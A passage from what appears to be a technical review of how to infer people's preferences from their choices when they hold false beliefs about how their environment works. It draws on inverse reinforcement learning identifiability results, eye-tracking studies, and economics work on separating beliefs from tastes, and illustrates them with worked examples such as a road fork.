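An observer might therefore learn about a rejected road by asking a driver whether the turn they took made them late, and recording where on a map they look while deciding. Gerstenberg and colleagues, however, counted a look only if it landed within 100 pixels of the path that B would really have taken. Someone with a false belief about how the ball moves would look elsewhere, and their looks would fall into the category "other". To recover a false belief, the observer would instead have to estimate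 the imagined path from the looks.

### Software that reads a user's prediction

Most of these experiments analysed the eye data afterwards, but Arthur, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based attention computing*, built a virtual racquet game that uses the player's gaze during play. A ball comes out of one of two holes in a wall, which are about 85 degrees apart in the player's view, so the player cannot easily watch both. The program checks which side the player is looking at 50 milliseconds before each launch and treats that as the player's prediction. It then launches the ball from that side 80% of the time.

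In an earlier block, the ball usually came from one side, and 32 of the 36 players analysed typically looked towards that side. A hit earned the same sound from either side, which comes close to the equal-value control. The match is imperfect because a player may watch the side where a shot would be harder. Arthur, Borg and colleagues point out that tennis players balance what is likely against what they need to prepare for.

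When the program sent the ball from the side the player was not watching, players hit fewer balls, and their pupils widened more than in a comparison condition (d = 0.77). The misses are weak evidence of a false expectation, since anyone looking the wrong way has less time to react. Some of the pupil response may also come from the effort of turning quickly. Asking players to predict the side with a button press on some trials would have checked the program's inferences from gaze more directly.

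A similar program could track where a beginner looks after pushing the tiller. If they look towards open water while the boat turns towards the pier, they probably expected it to turn the other way. If they look at the pier, they may want to hit it or may have just realised that they are about to.

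## Keeping the reward fixed while beliefs vary: new environments and different people

In calibration tasks, the observer changes what a person wants and relies on their belief about the dynamics staying the same. The observer can also do the reverse and watch someone whose beliefs about the dynamics change while their wants stay the same. Many rewards fit a person's choices under one belief, but fewer of them also fit the choices that person makes under another.

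Two people from the first section show how this works. Both believe that Left leads to A with probability 0.8, and both go Left with log-odds of 1.2. One prefers A by 2 and doesn't care which way they turn. The other prefers B by 3, but gets 3 more from turning left than from turning right. Now suppose roadworks make each turn lead to A half of the time, and both people know it. Their preferences between A and B no longer affect the choice, so the log-odds fall to 0 for the person who prefers A and rise to 3 for the person who likes turning left.

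If c is the extra value of turning left, the log-odds are (2q − 1)Δ + c. Subtracting the log-odds after the roadworks, L₂, from the log-odds before them, L₁, cancels c and gives

Δ = (L₁ − L₂) / (2(q₁ − q₂)).

This comes to 2 for one person and −3 for the other, as it should.

### Two known environments determine the reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let T₁ and T₂ be the dynamics in two environments, π₁ and π₂ the person's policies there, and V₁ and V₂ their value functions. One reward has to fit both policies, so for every state and action

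log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) V₁(s') = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) V₂(s').

The observer knows everything in these equations except the values, so the equations are linear in the values. The 7×7 grid with four buttons gives 196 equations in 98 unknown values.

Suppose two different sets of values solve the equations. Subtracting one solution from the other cancels the policies, so the differences W₁ and W₂ must satisfy

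W₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) W₁(s') = W₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) W₂(s').

Each side is a potential-shaping term, so the observer can't determine the reward if some change to it, other than adding a constant, counts as shaping in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same point. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the last equation holds only when W₁ or W₂ is constant. In such environments, the observer knows the person's values up to a constant, and the formula from the first section gives the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on choices. The result also covers environments with different discount factors.

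The condition is hard to check in this form. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a count of independent equations. With n states, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. All 100 randomly generated tests with 18 states and 5 actions had the required 35 independent equations. Even two versions of a 100-cell grid met this condition when a move went to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

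Environments that are too similar make the estimate imprecise, though. At the fork, if q₁ is 0.8 and q₂ is 0.75, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the log-odds causes an error of 1 in Δ.

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer uses. If the state includes the weather, a bonus for sunny days never affects what anyone does, because no one can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state contains a variable that the person's actions can't affect. In a model of a firm's investment with random productivity, they found only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward. They could still recover the reward exactly by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the firm's sales, capital and investment).

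An assistant may not need to know the full reward. In a windy grid, Rolland and colleagues could not identify the reward, but after observing experts under four wind patterns, they could work out the best policy for any other pattern. They also give an exact condition for when two environments are enough to plan in a third. To apply this to false beliefs, we can treat two people's beliefs as the two environments and the real dynamics as the third. If the condition holds, the assistant can use any reward that fits both people's choices to find the best plan in the real world.

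### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can alter the environment can look for versions that reveal more about a person's reward. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes choosing environments where plans based on the current estimate of the reward would probably do worst. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environment where they calculate that an expert's choices would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

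They tested this with simulated experts in 100 random mazes of 49 cells, with the same three goals in every maze. The best version of their method estimated the reward as well from 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did from 100. In another test, they inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations and used it to plan in 1,000 new environments. When the training environments differed unevenly, the largest loss of value was 0.126 with active selection, 0.165 with the earlier environment-design method, 0.196 with environments taken in turn and 0.244 with a single environment.

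The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert knew this and moved at random, which showed that it valued all reachable cells equally. A real person might not know about the walls. They might walk towards a goal, reach a wall and stay there looking for a way through, and the observer would conclude that they liked that spot.

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, but with an added error proportional to the value the expert loses by choosing badly. This error can be large when the expert's beliefs are seriously mistaken.

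### When the person does not notice the change

The two-environment theorem holds for people with false beliefs only if T₁ and T₂ are the dynamics they believe in. Cao and colleagues instead estimate the dynamics by counting the transitions that actually occurred. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert in an environment that changes over time, provided the expert adapts to the changes.

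Suppose Left used to lead to A 80% of the time, but roadworks have reduced this to 30%. The person knew the old figure, prefers A by 2 and doesn't otherwise care which way they turn. The observer assumes the person also knows the new figure.

| After the roadworks, the person | Believed q | Log-odds of Left | Inferred Δ | Inferred taste for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| understands the change | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2 | 0 |
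| has learned part of it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| has not noticed | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the person hasn't noticed the roadworks, the observer concludes that they don't care where they end up and like turning left. An assistant acting on this would keep turning left, and the person would reach A 30% of the time instead of the 70% they could have achieved.

The same thing happens in larger tasks. If the policy doesn't change, the two log π terms cancel, and in value-distinguishing environments only constant values solve the equations. The inferred reward is then log π plus a constant, which is the trivial reward from the first section. It is now the only reward that fits, whereas many rewards fit when there was a single environment.

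The equations can catch some mistakes of this kind, because under Cao and colleagues' theorem there may be no reward that fits both policies. In the grid, finding the values takes at most 97 of the 196 equations, which leaves at least 99 as checks. If someone has learned only part of a change, their policies will usually fail some of these checks. But someone who hasn't noticed the change keeps the same policy, which passes every check because the trivial reward fits it in any environment.

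At the fork, even a partial learner can pass. If the person's belief always moves 40% of the way from 0.8 to the real figure, their choices in any number of environments will fit a preference of 0.8 for A and a taste of 0.72 for turning left.

If a person's behaviour stays the same after a real change, that is evidence about their belief. If the observer knows that the person cares only about places, log-odds of 1.2 both before and after the roadworks mean that q has not changed, whatever Δ is. An observer who doesn't know this can test it by telling the person about the roadworks. Someone who wanted to reach A will start going Right if they believe the news, while someone who likes turning left will carry on as before.

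### One environment that the person fully understands

Suppose the observer knows that the person cares only about places but doesn't know what they believed before or after the roadworks. Log-odds of 1.2 and then −0.8 fit all of these people:

| Belief before | Belief after | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | −2 |

The observer learns the ratio (2q₂ − 1)/(2q₁ − 1), which is −2/3 in every row. From this, the observer can tell that the person changed their mind about which turn is more likely to lead to A, but not which turn they now believe that is. More environments don't help, because each one adds another unknown belief, just as each new day added an unknown preference when the rewards were unknown.

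A single transparent environment solves this problem. Suppose the observer cuts down the hedges at the fork, so the person can see that Left leads straight to A and Right straight to B. Now q = 1, and the log-odds equal Δ. If they are 2, the person prefers A by 2, and the earlier choices imply beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3. Unlike a calibration task, this method doesn't require the observer to know in advance what the person wants.

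If the person may also prefer turning left, the observer needs another transparent environment, with A on the right. The log-odds of turning left are Δ + c when A is on the left and −Δ + c when A is on the right. Their average is c, the preference for turning left, and half their difference is Δ, the preference for A.

A person's slight doubt about what they see causes only a limited error in the observer's estimate. If they believe only 90% of what they see, so that q = 0.9, the log-odds are 1.6 and the observer underestimates Δ by a fifth. The estimate still has the right sign as long as the person thinks that Left is more likely to lead to A. By contrast, when the observer wrongly assumes that a person has noticed a change, the observer may infer no preference at all.

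Making an environment transparent is harder when there are many states and actions. The observer could draw a line showing where each push of the tiller would take the boat, but the beginner would have to trust the line and have time to read it. For the driver who avoids the bridge, a map with live traffic might be enough. A driver who keeps avoiding the bridge when the map shows it is clear probably dislikes the bridge or doesn't trust the map.

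*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) reports a similar result for people who decide how much to find out before they choose. Once an observer has identified people's utilities and how hard they find it to gather information, the observer can also infer their initial beliefs from their choices, even if those beliefs are false. But an observer who doesn't already know the initial beliefs can recover only some features of one of the utilities.

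### Pooling people who share preferences

The same equations describe people who share a reward but differ in their beliefs. If everyone at the fork prefers A by the same Δ, and person i has belief q_i, that person's log-odds are (2q_i − 1)Δ. Each new person, like each new environment, adds another unknown belief, so even observing a thousand commuters might not reveal which place they all prefer.

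Pooling helps when the observer knows someone's belief. Suppose a local driver has used the fork for years and surely knows that Left leads to A 80% of the time. If the local's log-odds are 1.2, then Δ = 2, and a visitor with log-odds of −0.4 must believe that Left leads to A 40% of the time. If the observer knows several people's beliefs, for example from asking them, disagreement between them is useful because two people with different beliefs are equivalent to one person in two environments. Rolland and colleagues' condition shows whether the beliefs differ enough.

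However, the visitor may have different preferences from the local. A visitor who knows the roads as well as the local but prefers B by 0.67 also has log-odds of −0.4. An observer who assumes that everyone has the same preferences would mistake this difference for a false belief.

### Changing beliefs with information

The observer can change one person's belief and watch what that person does, which avoids comparing different people. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, did this with undergraduates at New York University. They asked students what they expected to earn with each major, how able they thought they were in it and how likely they were to graduate with it. They then gave the students accurate figures about graduates in each major and asked again.

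In a simplified model, a student's log-odds of choosing economics over history are α times the difference in expected earnings, plus a taste for economics. If learning the real figures doesn't change that taste, it cancels when we subtract the student's first log-odds from the second, as the taste for turning left did at the fork.

Comparing different students gives a worse estimate, because students who like a subject also tend to expect higher earnings from it. Suppose each extra $10,000 a year that a student expects from economics adds 0.1 to their log-odds of choosing it over history. One student expects economics to pay $10,000 more than history and likes the two equally, so their log-odds are 0.1. A second student expects $30,000 more and likes economics enough to add another 1, so their log-odds are 1.3. Comparing the two suggests that each $10,000 adds 0.6, six times the true effect.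 If the second student then learns that the difference is only $20,000, their log-odds fall to 1.2, and this change of 0.1 matches the true effect.

Wiswall and Zafar found the same kind of bias in their data, where comparing different students greatly exaggerated the effect of expected earnings. Using each student's change in beliefs, they estimated that a 1% rise in expected earnings from a major raised the chance of choosing it by only 0.03% to 0.07% of its previous value. Tastes mattered most in the choice of major. They still estimated that the average change in students' plans after receiving the information was worth the equivalent of at least $3,665 a year in extra income.

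Wiswall and Zafar point out that these "tastes" include not only what students enjoy but also the cost of switching majors, which rises as students get closer to graduating. They may also include false beliefs that the survey didn't measure. For example, a student who wrongly expects to find statistics boring would appear to have a distaste for it. The estimates also rely on what students said they would probably do, since most had not yet graduated at the time of the analysis.

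Sometimes beliefs change without an experiment. Bonhomme and Denis, in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, use two rounds of an Italian survey that asked people about their spending, current income and expected future income. They assume that each person's preferences stay the same between the rounds, which lets them use changes in beliefs to estimate how much expectations affect spending. They find that expected income affects spending even after accounting for current income.

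To predict the effect of a new tax, however, Bonhomme and Denis assume that people understand it fully. Under this assumption, a permanent 10% tax lowers both current and expected future income by 10%. Someone who doesn't realise the tax is permanent would respond mainly to the fall in current income. Bonhomme and Denis calculate the effect of current income separately from the effect of changed expectations, so an observer with data on how people's expectations respond to taxes could correct the prediction.

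Preferences may also change between observations. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, allow for this by assuming that changes are rare. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, extends each period for as long as one reward can explain the choices, and so finds the smallest possible number of changes. But it assumes that the person knows the dynamics, so an observer using it would probably mistake a change in the person's beliefs for a change in their preferences.

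### Telling different beliefs from different preferences

Economists who study discrimination have long tried to separate beliefs from preferences. An employer who offers lower wages to one group may dislike its members or believe they are less productive. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "isodiscrimination curve" for all the combinations of dislike and belief that produce the same treatment. At the fork, the combinations of q and Δ that give log-odds of 1.2 form a curve of the same kind.

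Researchers often try to find the right point on the curve by measuring the groups' actual productivity. If the groups are equally productive, the researchers attribute the lower wages to dislike. This again assumes rational expectations, so they misclassify an employer who doesn't dislike the group but wrongly thinks its members are less productive. Bohren and colleagues reviewed nearly three decades of discrimination research in ten economics journals and found that 61.9% of papers distinguished tastes from beliefs, but only 6.7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

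Besides asking employers what they believe, Bohren and colleagues suggest giving them more of the same kind of information about each worker, such as customer reviews. As reviews accumulate, employers have less reason to rely on beliefs about the group, so any remaining difference in treatment reflects dislike. This test measures the dislike but doesn't show which beliefs caused the rest of the difference. Researchers can also give employers accurate information about the groups. If employers then treat the groups more equally, false beliefs were probably part of the cause.

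How people behave over time can provide further evidence. According to *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg showed that, under their model, how discrimination develops can reveal whether it comes from tastes, accurate beliefs or inaccurate ones.

*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) examines choices by several people who may have different tastes but learn from the same information. For example, two drivers might hear the same traffic reports and choose each morning between the bridge and a tunnel. Both prefer the bridge when it is clear and the tunnel when the bridge is jammed, but one minds jams more. If they have the same beliefs, the driver who minds jams less will take the bridge whenever the other does. If only one driver takes the bridge on Monday and only the other takes it on Tuesday, their beliefs must differ or their tastes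 have changed.

Noise in the drivers' choices would also produce an occasional swap, so the observer needs data from many mornings. Drivers who never swap may still have different beliefs, because a driver who is always more optimistic about the traffic looks the same as one who minds jams less.

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) offers a test of whether a person's beliefs are correct. Suppose a driver can take $7 for certain or a bet that pays $10 if the bridge is clear, and their other choices show that they take the bet only when they think the chance is at least 70%. If the bridge is clear on only half of the mornings when they take the bet, their beliefs are wrong. The test requires money to be worth the same to the driver whether or not the bridge is jammed. If a jam spoils their day so much that they hardly care about the $7, they will take the bet even when they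 think the chance is below 70%, and the observer will mistake this for optimism about the traffic.

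## Restricting beliefs to a structured family of errors

If an observer has only an old record of choices and cannot set new tasks, question the person or change the environment, they can still assume that the person makes only certain kinds of mistake. In the 7×7 grid, an unrestricted belief has 9,408 unknowns. If the person can only have the four buttons mixed up, in the same way everywhere, there are just 24 possible beliefs. One task with unknown rewards on the cells supplies 98 equations about the belief, which is plenty to identify which of the 24 the person holds.

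The reward must also be restricted. Otherwise, every belief in the family fits every record, however small the family is. Requiring the reward to depend only on location may not be enough. Suppose a person moves along a corridor of cells using two buttons, and the observer assumes the person either knows which button goes which way or has them reversed. A person who knows the buttons and gives the cells values V makes the same choices as a person who has them reversed and gives the cells values −V.

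Knowing that only one cell holds something the person wants helps show whether they think the buttons are reversed. Someone who knows the buttons presses towards that cell from both sides, while someone who thinks they are reversed presses away from it. But a person who always presses "right" may want the right-hand end, or may think the buttons are reversed and want the left-hand end.

### Menus of candidate beliefs

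The simplest family is a list. The observer writes down candidate beliefs T₁, T₂ and so on, gives each a prior probability, and applies Bayes' rule:

p(T_k, r | record) ∝ p(T_k) p(r) Π π(a|s; r, T_k),

where the product runs over the recorded choices. Teaching is a natural use for this, because a teacher usually knows what a student is trying to do, so only the belief is unknown. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, developed such a framework. A fuller account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two lab experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs in a simple environment about as accurately as human observers did.

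*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths) applies the idea to algebra. Its candidate beliefs include wrong rules, or "mal-rules", such as turning 3(2+5x) into 6+5x. Suppose a teacher thinks there is an 80% chance that a student understands brackets and a 20% chance that the student has this wrong rule. A student who understands brackets would make the error on 5% of problems, and one with the wrong rule would make it on 90%. After one such error, the probability of the wrong rule is 82%, and after two it is 99%.

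The probabilities of the candidates on a menu must sum to 1 even if the truth is not among them. Suppose the student makes the error on 10 of 20 problems, perhaps because their attention wanders. Neither candidate predicts that, but the wrong rule comes closer, so its probability still rises above 99%.

When the goal is unknown, the observer has to infer beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated diners walking to restaurants. The diners can be wrong about the current state of the world rather than the dynamics, but the inference works the same way. The family of errors also includes choice noise and a tendency to give in to nearby temptations, which a diner may or may not foresee.

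In one example, a diner takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. The observer knows that a noodle shop is closed, but not whether the diner knows. The diner may have been avoiding a doughnut shop, choosing carelessly, or hoping for noodles. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the diner firmly believed that the noodle shop was open, but otherwise it is no evidence about the diner's taste for noodles.

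The choice of family can reverse the inferred preference. Another diner went to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A model without temptation infers that this diner prefers doughnuts, while the full model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe. That probability also depends on the prior, and rises if the observer thinks very noisy choices are less likely. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and the participants also favoured explanations based on temptation. This shows that the family resembles the way people explain each other's behaviour, but not that the explanations are right, because the routes were drawings and there were no real diners whose preferences could be checked.

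### Wrong constants and swapped controls

A person may have the form of the physics right but a constant wrong, as the Lunar Lander players seemed to with the game's speed. The observer then estimates the constant instead of a table of probabilities. In the simulation by Reddy and colleagues of a user who ignores inertia, the belief along each axis had the form

next position = position + c₁ × velocity + c₂ × push,

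next velocity = c₃ × velocity + c₄ × push.

The real values of c₁ to c₄ were 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the user's were 1, 1, 0 and 0. With four values for each of two axes, the algorithm had to find eight numbers from tasks with known goals.

If the person's goals are unknown, an observer may be unable to infer their beliefs even when only one physical constant is in question. Suppose someone rolls a ball off a table of height H to hit a target at distance D. Under gravity g, the required speed is D√(g/2H). A person who thinks gravity is half its true strength and aims at a target two metres away chooses the same speed as a person who is right about gravity and aims at one 1.41 metres away. Changing the table's height does not help, because the speed depends on the target and the belief only through D√g. The observer has to know the target for at least one roll.

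A person may also understand the environment but confuse the controls. Reddy and colleagues describe this with an "action intent prior",

T(s'|s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,b) f(b|s,a),

where the sum runs over actions b, and f(b|s,a) is the probability the person gives to action a doing what b really does. This is the restriction that cut the minimum number of grid tasks from 64 to 4. If the confusion is the same in every cell, f contains only 12 free numbers.

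The formula cannot describe someone who expects a button to do something that no button does. Suppose Left at the fork really leads to A 80% of the time. Swapping the turns, wholly or partly, can produce any q between 0.2 and 0.8, but not 0.95. An overconfident person with q = 0.95 and Δ = 1.33 has log-odds of 1.2. The observer fits this perfectly by assuming that the person knows the controls, and reports Δ = 2, which overstates the preference by 50%.

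### Priors near the truth

The observer can treat beliefs as less likely the further they are from reality, rather than excluding them. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters κP(s'|s,a). The person's beliefs then centre on the real dynamics P, and a larger κ keeps them closer. For an event with a real probability of 0.8, κ = 15 gives beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With these parameters, the person is assumed to give zero probability to any outcome that cannot happen, so the observer must add a little to each parameter if the person might think such outcomes are possible.

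Such a prior always produces an answer, but at the fork that answer depends partly on the prior, however much data there is. Suppose Left really leads to A 65% of the time and the log-odds of going Left are 1.2. Three observers with unlimited data all use a bell-shaped prior for Δ, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and a bell-shaped prior for q, centred on 0.65. They differ only in how far they think people's beliefs stray from the truth.

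| Standard deviation of the prior for q | Most probable q | Most probable Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 2.0 |

Their estimates would be the same whether the person had q = 0.65 and Δ = 4 or q = 0.8 and Δ = 2. An observer who uses such a prior should therefore show how the estimate changes with the prior's width.

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) uses Dirichlet distributions to infer rewards from people's ratings of a robot. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who does not know this may give it a low rating for avoiding the living room, and the robot would wrongly learn that the owner wants it to go in there.

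In their model, the person imagines how the robot should behave, given their own reward and their belief about what the robot's actions do. They then rate a demonstration of n steps by how well it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (Π π(a|s))^(1/n).

Here π is the policy the person imagines, and the product runs over the robot's steps. If the person gives each of four steps a probability of 0.8, they rate the demonstration 8 out of 10. If they instead give one step a probability of 0.1, the rating falls to 4.8.

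Ratings cover steps that the person would never take, which a record of their own choices might miss. But the expected rating depends on the reward and the belief only through the imagined policy π, so even unlimited ratings reveal only that policy, and the degeneracy between reward and belief remains. The prior separates belief from reward here, together with the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state.

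Gong and Zhang tested the method in a 7×7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. They simulated raters who believed either that the robot's up and down actions were reversed or that all four directions were rotated. In a user study with a coffee-delivering robot, they changed the robot's appearance to give people false beliefs about what it could do. They report that their method recovered the true reward better than a variant of SERD and two methods that assumed correct beliefs. When people's beliefs were biased, methods that didn't account for the bias could infer the opposite of their real preferences.

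A more recent randomised study supports the premise. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) conclude that people's misconceptions about dynamics can affect the feedback they give, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference.

### Identifying beliefs and preferences from choices over time

An and colleagues restrict how beliefs and rewards can change over time, rather than the kind of mistake a person can make. Their method uses the approach of a final date to recover both the beliefs and the reward from choices alone.

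Let K be a reference action and a another action, and let ℓ_t be the log-odds of a over K in year t. As before, subtracting one year's log-odds from the next year's leaves only beliefs multiplied by changes in value. The soft Bellman equation links each year's changes in value to the next year's, and using this link to eliminate them leaves

X Δℓ_t − Y Δℓ_(t−1) = Δ log π_t(K),

where Δ now means the change from the year before, each term lists all the states but one, and the right-hand side is measured relative to that last state. The observer can calculate all three changes from the choices. The unknown matrices X and Y contain only beliefs and the discount factor γ. If D is the matrix of believed differences between the effects of a and K, and M describes how the believed effects of K differ between states, then X = MD⁻¹ and Y = D⁻¹/γ.

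These equations are linear in X and Y, so they are easy to solve. With three states, X and Y contain eight unknown numbers, and each year's equation gives two constraints. Four equations are enough, and they require six consecutive years of choices. The proof relies on the following conditions.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The reward does not change over time | It cancels when we subtract one year from the next |
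| The belief does not change over time | The same X and Y apply in every year |
| Choices change enough from year to year | Otherwise the equations repeat each other |
| The person thinks a and K have sufficiently different effects | Otherwise D has no inverse |
| The observer knows the belief about one action in one state | The equations contain only differences between beliefs |
| The observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of choice noise | They are needed to turn choices into values |
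| Unseen preference shocks do not affect the next state | Otherwise the transitions depend on something the observer cannot see |
| The reward of K is zero in every state | This anchors the reward once the beliefs are known |

The degeneracy breaks because a single reward must fit choices that change as the final date approaches. For any one year, the recipe from the first section still produces a reward to match any belief, but for most wrong guesses about the belief, that reward differs from year to year. If people chose the same way every year, all the changes in the equation would be zero and every belief would satisfy it.

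Even then, the observer cannot infer one kind of belief from choices. Suppose someone becomes five percentage points more confident of a high income next year, whatever they do and whatever they earn now. This adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it never affects a choice. The observer must therefore know one of the beliefs in advance.

People without a final date may make the same choices every year, so An and colleagues get variation from a second state variable, such as an economy-wide figure. This variable must affect the reward linearly and change independently of the first, and people must predict it correctly. The observer must also know every belief about one action. Chen (2025), in *Identifying Beliefs in Continuous-Action Dynamic Models*, instead uses firms that can substitute one action for another in building up the same stock. Chen applies this method to American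 electric utilities, which underestimated movements in the price of pollution permits and so adjusted too slowly.

An and colleagues applied the final-date method to 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, with age 60 as the final date. They classified household incomes up to $17,000 as low and those above $150,000 as high. They assumed that high-income households in which the wife worked had correct beliefs. The table compares the other households' estimated beliefs with what happened.

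| Income now | Does the wife work? | Believed chance of staying in the same band | Observed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 39.4% | 74.7% |
| Low | Yes | 56.5% | 75.2% |
| Medium | No | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Medium | Yes | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| High | No | 24.5% | 75.6% |

Some of these beliefs are implausible. Low-income households in which the wife did not work supposedly believed they had a 25% chance of an income above $150,000 the next year, when the observed figure was 0.2%. A more likely explanation is that one of the conditions fails. The model holds the taste for work fixed from age 39 to 60, so if women work less because their health declines or their husbands retire, the method attributes the change to beliefs about income.

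The choices may also contain little information about these beliefs. Although the estimated beliefs are far from correct, replacing them with correct ones has only a small effect on the predicted chance that a 55-year-old works, which changes from 45.9% to 47.5% on a low income, from 63.0% to 64.6% on a medium one, and from 65.0% to 61.2% on a high one. In simulations with 2,500 people, the method estimated the rewards accurately on average, while assuming rational expectations produced errors of 22% to 40%. But the method estimated the beliefs poorly. Its estimates of one probability with a true value of 0.6 averaged 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The method may therefore be more useful for estimating rewards when people's beliefs are wrong than for estimating the beliefs themselves.

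### How far a slightly wrong model moves the reward

No family will contain exactly the right belief, so it matters how much a small error in the model of the person can distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that the distortion can be large. When actions are continuous, the squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value even if the person behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, in every state and under every reward. The proof uses a contrived person who, under one particular reward, strongly favours tiny ranges of actions around the recorded ones.

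They also prove a more hopeful result. Let θ be the numbers that describe the reward, such as the value of reaching a goal. Suppose the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × policy divergence,

where the policy divergence measures how far the assumed policy is from the person's real one under the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Concavity rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation example in which this does happen, so the condition is not automatic.

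For false dynamics beliefs, they show that the policy divergence is at most

2|A| R Δ_P / (1−γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R the largest reward, and Δ_P the largest total difference between the believed and assumed probabilities for any state and action. The error therefore shrinks to nothing as the assumed belief approaches the real one. At realistic sizes, though, the bound guarantees very little. In their own grid experiments, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, it equals 75,000 times Δ_P, while the squared error in θ could never exceed 9.

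In the fork example, the bound is weak when the assumed belief is near 50%. If q = 0.55, then c is at most 0.0025, and the bound multiplies the policy divergence by at least 800. Errors in reported probabilities near 50% had such large effects for the same reason.

The experiments produced milder errors than the bound allows. In three grids, moves went astray 30% of the time, but the simulated person underestimated this risk and so took dangerous routes to a distant goal. The observer assumed that the person knew the real risk. As the person's underestimate grew, the error in the goal's inferred value rose less than proportionally to the policy divergence. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in a version of Lunar Lander in which simulated players misjudged the sideways thrusters and the observer had to infer where they wanted to land.

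They also recorded ten real players, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. When the observer's model mixed near-optimal play with this imitation, the inferred landing site became more accurate as the share of imitation grew. This shows that rewards are inferred more accurately when the model is closer to people's real behaviour. But the researchers improved the model by adding imitated behaviour directly, so the result does not show that an observer who picks a plausible family of false beliefs will get close enough to real behaviour.

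All these results assume that the correct model would identify a unique reward, so they don't address the degeneracy. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a related bound for rewards learned from human feedback when part of the state is hidden. One term in the bound shrinks with more feedback, but another is proportional to the error in the estimated beliefs about the hidden state.

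### Why a good fit does not validate a family

The policy divergence in these bounds compares the model with the person under the true reward. An observer who checks the fit instead uses the reward they have just inferred, under which the model fits best. Suppose a person at the fork has q = 0.2 and Δ = −2, and the observer's family contains only q = 0.8. The observer infers Δ = 2, and the model predicts the person's choices perfectly. Under the true reward, the same model would predict that the person goes Left 23% of the time, when they actually do so 77% of the time.

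A bad fit is more informative than a good one. In the grid, a badly wrong family with one or two parameters will usually violate many of a task's 98 equations about the belief, which shows the observer that either the family or the restriction on the reward is false. A family that satisfies the equations has passed a real test, but a rival might satisfy them too, as the two beliefs about the corridor would.

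Fitting several families shows how much depends on the choice between them. Hong and colleagues describe people who overestimate their control with T proportional to Pⁿ, where a larger n makes the likeliest outcome seem more certain. If Left really leads to A 65% of the time and the log-odds are 1.2, the families give these answers:

| Assumed error | Believed q | Inferred Δ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 4 |
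| Overestimates control, n = 2 | 0.78 | 2.2 |
| Overestimates control, very large n | 1 | 1.2 |
| Has the turns reversed | 0.35 | −4 |

An observer who can rule out reversed turns knows that the person wants A, but not how much. Ruling them out takes evidence from outside the record, and asking the person where Left leads would probably be enough.

The most direct check is again a held-out task with a known reward, where the observer can measure the policy divergence under the true reward. If no such task is possible, the family should at least predict data the observer did not use to fit it, such as where the person says a ball will land or where they look before it lands. These data are useful because the reward has much less influence on where someone expects a ball to land than on their choices, almost any of which the observer can explain by adjusting the reward.

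## Comparing trajectories so that beliefs about the future drop out

Someone watching a film of a drive to work doesn't have to predict the traffic, because the film shows it. An observer can therefore show people pairs of clips and ask which they prefer, without estimating their beliefs about anything the clips show. Each clip, or partial trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions that starts in state s₀ and ends T steps later in state s_T.

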